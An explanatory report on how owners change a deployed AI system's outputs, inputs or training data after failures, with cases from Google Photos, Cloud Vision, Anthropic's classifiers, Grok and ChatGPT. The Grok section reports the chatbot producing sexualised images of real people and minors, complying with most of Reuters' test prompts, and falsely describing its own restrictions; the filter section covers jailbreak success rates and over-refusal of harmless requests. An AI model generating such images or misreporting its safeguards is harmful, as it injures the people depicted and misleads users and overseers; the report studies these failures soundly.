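# Changing outputs, inputs or training data after a deployed AI model fails

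## The three places where a deployed model can be changed

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, which patient a hospital treats first and which advertisement a person sees. Others write text or make pictures. A model is deployed once people outside its development team depend on what it returns. Some deployed models turn out to treat groups of people unequally or give harmful answers. An organisation that wants to keep such a system in service can change what the system may output, what the model receives as input, or the data from which the model learned. These changes are hard for users to tell apart because they see only that the answers are different.

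### From training data to an answer

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, developers gather examples, which for a lender would be past loans. Each example pairs a description of a case with its recorded answer. The items in the description, such as income or neighbourhood, are the features, and the recorded answer, here "repaid" or "defaulted", is the training label. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the function's predictions are as close as possible to the training labels over the whole set of examples. Training turns the set of examples, D, into the finished function, f.

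In use there are three steps. A new case x arrives, say a loan application. A preparation step, h, puts it into the form that f requires, perhaps by dropping the applicant's name and converting a postcode into a neighbourhood. The function f computes a score, for instance 0.62 for an estimated 62% chance of repayment. A last step, g, turns the score into an answer. For a lender g is usually a threshold, a cut-off at or above which an application succeeds, and the user receives the output label "approved" or "refused". What the user sees is therefore

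g(f(h(x)))

and never f alone. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the last step a stage of its own in the life of a model, because somebody still has to choose the threshold after training has finished. They also write the process as a chain of functions, but theirs starts further back, with the sampling of people and the measurement of features and labels. That is a useful reminder that D is itself the product of earlier choices.

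Training also uses the preparation step h, so f is fitted to that particular h. If the examples in D are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), training looks for the f that minimizes the sum of L(f(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ), where the loss L grows as a prediction departs from the training label.

A chatbot roughly follows the same scheme. The user's message is x. The step h places other text around it: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any documents the system has retrieved. The function f computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The step g picks a fragment, and a filter (a separate rule or classifier) may screen the finished answer. The fit is imperfect because each fragment g picks goes back into f as input for the next one.

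With this notation the three kinds of change are easy to define.

- Output-space modification changes g, after the model has computed its result. The owner moves a threshold, removes an output label or adds a filter on answers. The function f stays as it was.
- Input-space modification changes h or the set of features. The owner removes or adds a feature, rewrites a prompt, or alters the sources from which the system retrieves documents.
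- Training-data modification changes D: the examples, their training labels, or the feedback that serves as a label. It has no effect until the owner retrains the model or fine-tunes it, that is, trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### How the fairness literature sorts the same changes

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms use their own three-way division: pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper on a software toolkit of that name, bases the division on what a person is allowed to change. Someone who may change the training data can use pre-processing, and someone who may change the learning procedure can use in-processing. Someone who has to treat the finished model as a black box, such as a hospital that licenses a model from a vendor, can only use post-processing.

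Post-processing corresponds roughly to output-space modification, and pre-processing to training-data modification. In-processing has no counterpart among the three kinds of change, because it alters the training objective, for example by adding a penalty for discrimination to the loss, and can leave D, h and g unchanged. Most of the research uses in-processing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 use in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one.

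Changes to inputs are awkward to classify. Hort and colleagues count adding or removing features as pre-processing, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) does the same with feature selection. This makes sense because f fits one particular h, so an owner who drops a feature usually has to train again. For example, outside investigators looked for a less discriminatory set of features for the American lender Upstart after the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, raised concerns about the educational information in its model. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), whose account Black and Stoyanovich reprint in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, report that the investigators built a model for each of several combinations of features. The work took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

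An owner can avoid retraining by feeding the old model a constant in place of the missing feature, but the remaining weights still come from a training run in which that feature varied. So for a model that scores tables of data, input-space modification normally involves retraining. It differs from training-data modification in that it changes the table's columns rather than its rows and training labels.

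Hort and colleagues classify correcting the features of new cases at the time of use as post-processing, and they found only two publications that tried it. Classification is even less settled for language models. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, counts changes to prompts as pre-processing, along with changes to data. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which uses a language model in place of survey respondents, puts prompts under a fourth heading, intra-processing, for methods that act while a trained model is running. *FairLangProc* (2025), a paper on a software package, also uses the fourth heading and remarks that its contents closely resemble traditional post-processing. The disagreement seems to arise because "pre" and "post" can refer either to training or to the model's computation, and a prompt arrives after the first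 but before the second. Classifying methods by whether they change g, h or D avoids this problem.

| Change | Kind | Heading in the fairness literature |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for a score | Output-space | Post-processing |
| Feature removed, model retrained | Input-space | Pre-processing |
| Feature values corrected at the time of use | Input-space | Post-processing, for Hort and colleagues |
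| Prompt rewritten | Input-space | Pre-processing in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*; intra-processing in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* |
| Examples reweighted or relabelled | Training-data | Pre-processing |
| Penalty for discrimination added to the loss | None of the three | In-processing |
| Weights of a trained model edited | None of the three | Post-processing, for Hort and colleagues; intra-processing in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* |

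### Neighbouring measures and hard cases

The last row of the table needs explanation. An engineer can alter f directly in a trained model, without new examples. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) compares several ways to reduce bias in a language model that is already trained. Rewording the prompt changes h, and filtering the output changes g. The other two methods work inside f. One adds a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes before it answers. The other switches off individual units of the network. Such edits belong with changes to the training objective because both produce a different f from the same D. Withdrawing the system is a separate measure because it leaves no answer to modify.

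Some common measures are easy to misclassify. For example, a system prompt that forbids a chatbot to discuss a topic is an input-space modification, although it looks like a limit on output. The instruction enters through h, and its effect depends on how f responds to it, so the model can fail to follow it. A filter in g instead screens whatever the model has produced, and its failures are separate from the model's.

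When a company uses clicks on a thumbs-up button to train the model, those clicks are part of the training data, D, even though the button appears beneath an output. If the company only counts the clicks, the system doesn't change.

The third case is an agent, a model that acts through software tools, such as those for sending e-mails or deleting files. Suppose its owner withdraws permission to delete. If the surrounding software refuses any delete command from the model, the change is in g, and the permitted actions are the agent's output space. If the owner removes the delete tool from the list of tools in the prompt, the change is in h, and the model may still issue the command. The owner can do both, and the refusal in g then blocks deletion whatever the model does.

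### Three kinds of harm

Which change is suitable depends partly on what has gone wrong. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them under five themes. Three of these were already standard terms in research on machine learning, and they cover most failures that a change to a model could repair. (The other two concern relations between people and effects on society at large.)

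Allocative harm occurs when a system denies a person a good or an opportunity, as when a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when the user searches for an African American name. The stereotype does damage on its own, and it also leads to allocative harm if a lender sees the advertisements and turns an applicant away. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, which gives women a worse product without denying them a loan or insulting them.

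### What incident records show

Public databases of AI failures are one possible source of evidence on which changes organisations make and how well they work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the largest recent attempt to use these databases, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They used one news article for each entry. With GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, they extracted every action that the article reported after the incident, and then gave each entry up to five of 32 labels for types of response. The extraction found no response in 2,803 entries, and they classified 6,893.

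Two of the labels come close to the subject. One covers restrictions on a system's features, and the other covers restrictions on where or for what purpose an organisation may use it. Together they appear in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection, so feature restrictions alone account for at most that share. Legal and regulatory actions appear in 33.5% to 44.6%.

These shares are rough. The label for feature restrictions covers suspending an entire service as well as blocking one class of query, so it mixes output-space modification with withdrawal. The label is also wrongly applied in some cases and missing in others, as the cases that Popchanovska and colleagues traced in detail show. An entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the killer of two of his sons has the label, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of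 an unrelated news-summary tool. Neither of the entries on the technology site CNET has the label, although its publisher paused the site's AI-written articles after errors came to light. Two human annotators who labelled a sample of 300 entries agreed with each other somewhat less than either agreed with the language model, which suggests that applying the categories requires much judgement.

Retraining rarely appears in such records because, as Popchanovska and colleagues explain, companies document retraining, fine-tuning and other engineering fixes in internal files that they do not publish, while lawsuits, fines and public statements reach the newspapers. Companies also often announce a change without saying how they made it. When OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would help users reflect on personal problems instead of answering such questions directly, outsiders could not tell from the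 announcement whether the company had rewritten a system prompt, fine-tuned the model or added a filter. The article on the Norwegian case is more informative. It reports that ChatGPT now searches current news when it looks for information, which changes the retrieved sources and therefore h.

An earlier study suggests that companies are unlikely to fill the gap themselves. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses from developers or deployers, but only five were. These included Microsoft's statement on its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement on historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. The companies promised to learn from what had happened, but Richards and colleagues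 found nothing in the statements about what the companies would do differently.

The records also do not show whether a response worked, which Popchanovska and colleagues say they did not measure. Their labels do not distinguish steps that were only announced from steps that a company carried out. A high share for one type of response is evidence that journalists report it, but little evidence of its merit.

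### A lending example with known answers

Comparing the effects of different changes requires knowing which applicants would repay. Real lenders rarely know this, so this section uses an invented example. A lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Group membership is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law restricts unequal treatment. In each group, 60% of applicants would repay, or 480 people in A and 120 in B.

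The lender trains its model on the records of past borrowers, who match the applicants in number and make-up. Because of a systematic error, the records list 40 of B's 120 good payers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is therefore 480 out of 800, or 60%, in A, and 80 out of 200, or 40%, in B.

Applicants live in the North or the South of the city, and the North is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Within each group, neither repayment nor the error in the records depends on neighbourhood. Neighbourhood is therefore a proxy, meaning an input that gives information about group membership but none about repayment beyond what group membership already gives.

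The model receives each applicant's group and neighbourhood, and its score for each combination is that combination's recorded repayment rate. The lender approves applicants who score 0.55 or more.

| Group and neighbourhood | Applicants | Would truly repay | Repaid, according to matching past records | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, North | 640 | 384 | 384 | 0.60 | Approve |
| A, South | 160 | 96 | 96 | 0.60 | Approve |
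| B, North | 40 | 24 | 16 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| B, South | 160 | 96 | 64 | 0.40 | Refuse |

The lender approves everyone in A and no one in B. It lends to 320 people in A who will default and turns away 120 people in B who would have repaid. This is allocative harm, and the lender gains nothing from it, since B's true repayment rate of 60% is above the lender's threshold.

Suresh and Guttag call this type of fault measurement bias, which occurs when the recorded label stands in for the quantity of interest but is less accurate for one group. In their example, the engineer who built the smile detector had fixed it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and rarely rates women as suitable. He collects ratings of more women, but the model does not improve because the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

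A real lender would see only the 60% and the 40%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two assumptions one can make about such figures. The first is that the data reflect the underlying facts accurately, so the gap between the groups is real. The second is that the groups are in fact equal, so the gap may come from measurement. The example assumes the second, but in practice a lender could not tell from the figures alone which assumption is true.

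A routine accuracy test would not help either if the lender checked its decisions against further records from the same source. Approval agrees with the record for 60% of people in A, and refusal agrees with it for 60% of people in B, so the model looks equally accurate for both groups. But measured against what B's applicants would really do, refusal is correct for only 80 out of 200, or 40%.

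## Blocking labels and answers

The simplest change to g, the step that turns a score into an answer, is to forbid some answers. Let Y be the set of answers a system can return. For the lender, Y has two members, "approved" and "refused". For a program that tags photographs, it contains thousands of words, and for a chatbot, it contains every text the model could write. A restriction replaces Y with a subset, Y′, so that g can return only members of Y′, while the function f computes the same scores as before.

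An owner can delete an output label so that no user sees it. The owner can also keep the label but require a higher score before the system displays it, which removes the label only from doubtful cases. Neither method works well for a model that generates text or images, because nobody can list all the forbidden answers in advance. For these models, the owner adds a filter that checks each answer the model produces.

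### What happens when a label disappears

Suppose a tagging program has three labels for objects held in the hand: "gun", "monocular" and "tool". It displays the label with the highest score if that score is at least 0.50, and otherwise displays nothing. Someone uploads a picture of a hand-held thermometer, for which the program has no label. The table shows the results for this picture and two pictures of real pistols under four versions of g. All the numbers are invented.

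| | Thermometer | Pistol, clear picture | Pistol, dim picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "gun" | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Score for "monocular" | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Score for "tool" | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Original rule | gun | gun | gun |
| "Gun" deleted | no label | no label | no label |
| "Gun" deleted, other scores rescaled to add up to 1 | monocular | tool | monocular |
| "Gun" needs 0.80 | no label | gun | no label |

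With "gun" deleted, the thermometer gets no label, because the runner-up, "monocular", has a score of only 0.22. If the program rescales the remaining scores, that score rises to 0.22 divided by 0.39, or 0.56, and the thermometer is labelled "monocular", although f has detected no more evidence of one. Deleting "gun" also removes the correct label from both pistols. With the cut-off of 0.80 instead, only the pistol in the dim picture loses its label.

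No version of g makes f recognise a thermometer. f's scores are the same under every version, so a second product that uses them, such as a security camera that sends an alert when "gun" passes 0.50, would still raise a false alarm.

The lender has only two labels, so deleting "refused" leaves "approved" for everyone. This works well in the invented city, where the 120 people in B who would repay get their loans and the 200 new loans are repaid at the same 60% rate as those in A. But the lender is no longer using the model. A cautious lender would remove "refused" only from the automatic answers and send the applicants it would have refused to a loan officer. All 800 applicants in A would then be approved immediately, and all 200 in B would wait. The applicants in B would still score 0.40, and an officer who relied on that score, or on the records behind it, would refuse them. The allocative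 harm would continue, and B would also get slower service.

### Google Photos

In June 2015, soon after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and promised longer-term fixes. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees said the error occurred because the company had collected too few photographs of Black people for training and had not asked enough employees to test the feature before release. On this account, the fault lay in the training data, D, but Google's immediate repair changed g.

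Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, point out that the word and the picture become a problem only when the system puts them together. That suggests keeping the label for animals and suppressing it only on pictures of people. But g could apply such a rule only if f recognised the people in the picture, which f had just failed to do. Deleting the label everywhere does not depend on f recognising people.

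More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test of the block on a collection of 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company blocked all four words. The block applied to words rather than to animals, so searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys worked if they left out the word "monkey". Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans also worked. WIRED also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas. Some of them appeared under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", so they had lost only the label that named the animal.

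In 2023 The New York Times tried 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects on Google's app and three competitors.

| Service | Gorillas and other primates | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found lemurs, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys | Found most |
| Apple Photos | Found lemurs but not most other primates; "gorilla" worked only where the word appeared in the picture | Found them accurately |
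| Microsoft OneDrive | Found none | Found none |
| Amazon Photos | Returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla" | Returned similarly broad results |

Google's blank results are evidence of a block, but OneDrive's are not, because OneDrive could not find a cat either. Google's restriction also seems to have grown since 2018, when searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment.

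Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web with a picture, suggested a breed when given a picture of a dog. When given a picture of a gorilla, it offered no name but displayed similar pictures of other gorillas from the web, so the software could apparently tell gorillas from other things. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

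More recent evidence is more limited. Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) reports complaints about Ask Photos, a search feature that runs on Google's Gemini model, including that it struggles to find photos of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or ordinary poor search. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a clearer case of a blocked term. A user in a place where cannabis is legal got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" in a private photo library, while "beer" and "cigarette" worked normally. Searching for another word for the plant still found the pictures. Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters treat search words as chatbot requests, but this would not explain why the older search, which works without Gemini, also failed.

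The 2015 block ended the insult but made search worse for anyone with pictures of apes, a small loss that falls on all users alike. It did not fix the underlying quality-of-service harm, which was that the software recognised Black people less reliably. Blocking a label in the photo app also could not prevent errors in Google's Nest home-security camera. Years later, the camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, a person familiar with the matter told The New York Times. Google fixed that problem before customers had access to the product.

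### Labels for gender and guns

Some labels are harder to do without than "gorilla". Katzman and colleagues list reifying a group as a representational harm in image tagging, alongside stereotyping, demeaning and erasing it. A system reifies a group when it treats the group's boundaries as natural and visible, for instance by sorting all faces into two genders. Deleting a label can stop a system from reifying, stereotyping or demeaning a group, but it can also erase the group, as when a program has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

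In early 2020, Google announced that Cloud Vision, the image-tagging service it sells to software developers, would no longer use gender labels. It said that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance alone. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues (2022) measured the result by comparing the service's tags for the same 597 portraits before the change, in October 2018, and after it, in August 2021. The portraits show people of different races, all with a neutral expression and the same grey T-shirt, who had stated their own gender and race.

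In 2018 Cloud Vision used seven different tags for gender or age on these portraits. In 2021 it used none, although Google had announced only the removal of gender. The tag "beauty" had also disappeared. Google had said it would tag people with neutral words such as "person", but that tag, which the service had used in 2018, appeared on none of the 597 portraits in 2021. New tags included "human body" and "mammal". If the service had stopped calling people "person", it had ended one representational harm and moved towards another. Barlas and colleagues caution that a missing tag may have been removed from the vocabulary, which is a change to g, or that an updated model may give it lower scores on these pictures, which is a change to f. Outside observers can't always tell which has happened.

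Services that kept their gender labels made errors that Google avoided by dropping its own. Amazon correctly tagged 87% of the women and 23% of the men in 2018. In 2021 it correctly tagged 43% of the women and 82% of the men, so the errors had mostly shifted from men to women. Microsoft's service identified 6% of the women in 2021. The odds of a correct gender tag were lower for Black people than for Asian people, by about a fifth at Amazon and about an eighth at another service, Clarifai.

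Google used the milder kind of restriction in another case from 2020. *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (Kayser-Bril) describes an experiment by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. Cloud Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person with a hand-held thermometer "gun", and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". In a second experiment, on 3 April, it also labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer "gun", but the label changed to "monocular" when the experimenter laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand. By 6 April the service no longer labelled the picture "gun". Google said it had adjusted the confidence scores so that the service would return such labels more accurately.

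According to the same article, Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and saw no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tried several more images, also thought the errors might be simple inaccuracy. If so, a higher cut-off for "gun" is a sensible repair, because it removes low-confidence labels for everybody and keeps high-confidence ones. But it cannot change what the model associates with dark skin. In a later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that a dark overlay on a cartoon character's skin usually made Google's service label it an animal instead of a human. He concludes that Google had not yet dealt with the root cause, though he adds that only an independent audit could identify it. The cartoon tests are few and informal,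 but they suggest why blocking one label at a time is frustrating work, with "gorilla", "gun" and "mammal" each needing a separate complaint.

Whether a missing tag is better than a wrong one depends on who uses the tags. Katzman and colleagues compare a social media platform, which might well delete risky tags, with a service that describes pictures to blind people. The service's developers might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes getting a tag wrong, because their users cannot look at the picture to see what the tags omit.

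### Refusals, filters and hard-coded blocks

A chatbot that declines a request may do so for several reasons, which look much alike on the screen. Often the model writes the refusal itself, because its training included examples of declining such requests. That refusal comes out of f, and changing it means changing the training data or the prompt. A filter instead gives the request x and the answer y a harm score, c(x, y), and the user sees the answer only if the score is below a cut-off t. The permitted set is then

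Y′ = {y : c(x, y) < t}

and if y falls outside it, g returns a fixed message instead. Some filters examine the request alone and send the fixed message before the model has written anything. A hard-coded block is cruder. The software compares the answer with a list of words or names and stops when it finds a match.

Deleting a label from a photo app's vocabulary removes it completely. A filter only estimates whether an answer is harmful, so it lets some harmful answers through and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold t lets fewer harmful answers through but blocks more harmless ones.

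How much wrongly blocking harmless conversations matters depends on how rare harmful ones are. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 39,996 | 40,946 |
| Let through | 50 | 9,959,004 | 9,959,054 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

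Of the 40,946 blocks, 950 are right, which is about 2%. The filter looks accurate on both counts, and yet 98% of the people it stops have done nothing harmful. In general, if a share p of conversations is harmful, and the filter catches a share s of those and wrongly blocks a share w of the others, the proportion of correct blocks is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)w).

If p is one in 10,000, w would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 harmless conversations, for half of the blocks to be correct.

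These rates are close to real ones. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a set of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a research summary. The filters were meant mainly to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model cost 23.7% more. The refusal figure represents a net 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, a small number from which to estimate a rate for millions of people. *Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions an earlier prototype that resisted thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests.

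The next version, from 2026, refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs. If it also catches 95% of the harmful conversations in the example, wrong blocks would fall from about 40,000 to about 5,000. Of all blocks, 16% would be correct, seven times the earlier share, but the rest would still stop harmless conversations.

Most of the saving in computation comes from screening in two stages. A small first check examines every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. If, say, it flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocked 1% of those, users would get a wrong refusal in 0.05% of harmless exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on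 the new version, reports that this system uses one fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examines every exchange in full. The first check reads the model's activations, the intermediate values inside f, but doesn't change them, so the whole arrangement is still an output-space modification.

Some people find ways around any filter, and Anthropic writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The 95% in the arithmetic comes from tests with deliberate attacks, so a filter might do better or worse on harmful conversations in everyday use. Nobody outside the company can check how many such conversations there are.

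Wrong blocks also affect some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three "guardrails", the filters that screen a chatbot's conversations, with four filters that developers use to clean text before training. The guardrails' judgements correlated with those of a simple list of forbidden words. Earlier research had found that such lists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators, along with ordinary mentions of body parts and identities. Two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, gave similar verdicts, but Llama-Guard's differed, so what a chatbot may discuss depends partly on which guardrail its owner chose. Katzman and colleagues describe the same side effect at Tumblr, a blogging platform, where a ban on "adult content" meant to prevent one representational harm caused another by also removing posts from queer communities.

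### Grok's image restrictions

A restriction covers only the places where the owner applies it, as became publicly known in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok through the social network X, in a separate app and on its own website. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked it to undress people in photographs, and it did so on a large scale. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors.

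Grok had already had trouble with its system prompt, which is part of its input. This time the company restricted the chatbot's outputs, in several steps.

| Date | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users could generate or edit images | Grok on X, but not the separate app |
| 14 January | No editing of images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users | The Grok account on X |
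| 14 January | No generating of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | The Grok account and Grok in X, but only in places where such images are illegal |

Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports the first step. The others come from X's own statement, as quoted in Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). X spoke only of "technological measures", which could have been filters, new instructions in the prompt or something else. The third measure blocks by location, so the same request to the same model could succeed in one country and fail in another.

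Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the restrictions did not hold on Grok's own website or in Grok Imagine, its tool for making pictures and videos. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The next day Grok declined a request from the news channel Euronews and replied that xAI had blocked such images. A chatbot's description of its own restrictions is poor evidence because the model generates it like any other text, and the conversations examined the day before contradicted Grok's reply.

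Reuters tested Grok more systematically, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the person in a sexual or humiliating pose. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. In the first round, between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of these 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

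The share fell from 82% to 67%. With so few prompts, chance alone could explain the drop, and xAI did not answer questions about whether it had changed anything between the rounds. When Grok produced no such image, it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. Otherwise it returned an error message, gave no reply or made a picture of somebody else. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly the same prompts, so an effective restriction was technically possible at the time.

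The public part of the restriction reduced the number of sexualised pictures that the Grok account produced on X, where strangers saw them. It did less for the people in the photographs, because someone could still make the pictures in private and share them.

In June 2026 a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised images of well-known women. xAI removed the links that the journalists had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Removing individual pictures is the smallest possible restriction, because it blocks outputs one at a time and only after they have appeared. Regulators moved slowly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an inquiry in January and published an update on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January. An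 EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in early December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced those it already had.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and David Faber. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT began to write it again, but the other names stayed blocked. The answers stopped in mid-sentence, which suggests that a hard-coded rule separate from the model cut them off.

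The rule was plausibly a response to false claims ChatGPT had made about people on the list. Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery case in which he was the whistle-blower. Turley, an American law professor, wrote in the same year that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI did not publish the list or the reasons for it, so this explanation is an inference.

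Blocking a name suppresses true statements as well as false ones, and it affects everyone who shares the name. A student called David Faber, for example, could not have got help with a letter he needed to sign. The block also misses false statements that identify the person in another way, such as by referring to "the mayor".

A more basic objection to blocking is that it may not satisfy data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data must be accurate, and people have a right to have errors about themselves corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block information about this person but doing so would affect everything else the chatbot said about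 them. In 2025 noyb filed another complaint, for the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely called a killer, although the chatbot had stopped repeating the claim. Noyb argued that the false information could still be inside the model, and that hiding an error from users does not make a company compliant with the law.

The strength of this objection depends on the harm. Defamation requires that someone else reads or hears the statement, so a block that reliably keeps it off the screen prevents that harm. The right to correction goes further, because it applies to the data a company holds and uses, whether or not anyone sees them. This right is hard to apply to a language model, which has no entry for Brian Hood that an engineer could look up and amend, only weights that may produce a false sentence about him. Getting rid of that tendency requires changing the weights, either by training the model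 further or by trying to remove the knowledge itself.

### When a block is enough

The most obvious argument for blocking a label or answer is speed. The "gun" label disappeared from AlgorithmWatch's picture within three days. Gathering new photographs and training a model on them takes far longer, and people would keep receiving the offensive answer in the meantime. Blocking is also narrower than retraining, which may change the model's answers on any picture. When Google removed "gorilla", its app could still find pandas and poodles. The owner can also reverse a block by taking a word off a list.

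Deleting a label also makes the error impossible, whereas training can only make it rare. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each of them kept 1,000 pictures of people, and an improved model mistook a person for an ape once in a billion pictures, there would still be 500 such mistakes. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after 2015, made a similar argument to The New York Times. She said that people seldom need to find a gorilla and that a single mistake can do great damage. She supported removing the label "at least for a while".

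The argument is strongest when blocking withholds no correct answer. If appearance does not reveal gender, better training data would not let a tagger that has to judge by appearance apply gender labels properly, so removing those labels is a complete repair. The same holds for a sexualised picture of a real person who has not agreed to it, because greater accuracy would not make the picture acceptable. But a block on the label "gorilla" withholds the right label from a holiday photograph of a gorilla, and a block on answers about the mayor withholds true statements too. Similarly, a lender that merely stops saying "refused" still gives no loans to the 120 good payers in group B, who need them.

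For cases of this second kind, a block makes sense as a stopgap while the owner works on the model. But complaints stop once the offensive answer is gone, so the owner is under little pressure to finish. In 2023, eight years after its block, Google said it had diversified its image collections and improved its technology. It had never let users of the photo app judge the result, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the app still needed the block.

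## Adjusting scores and decisions after the model has run

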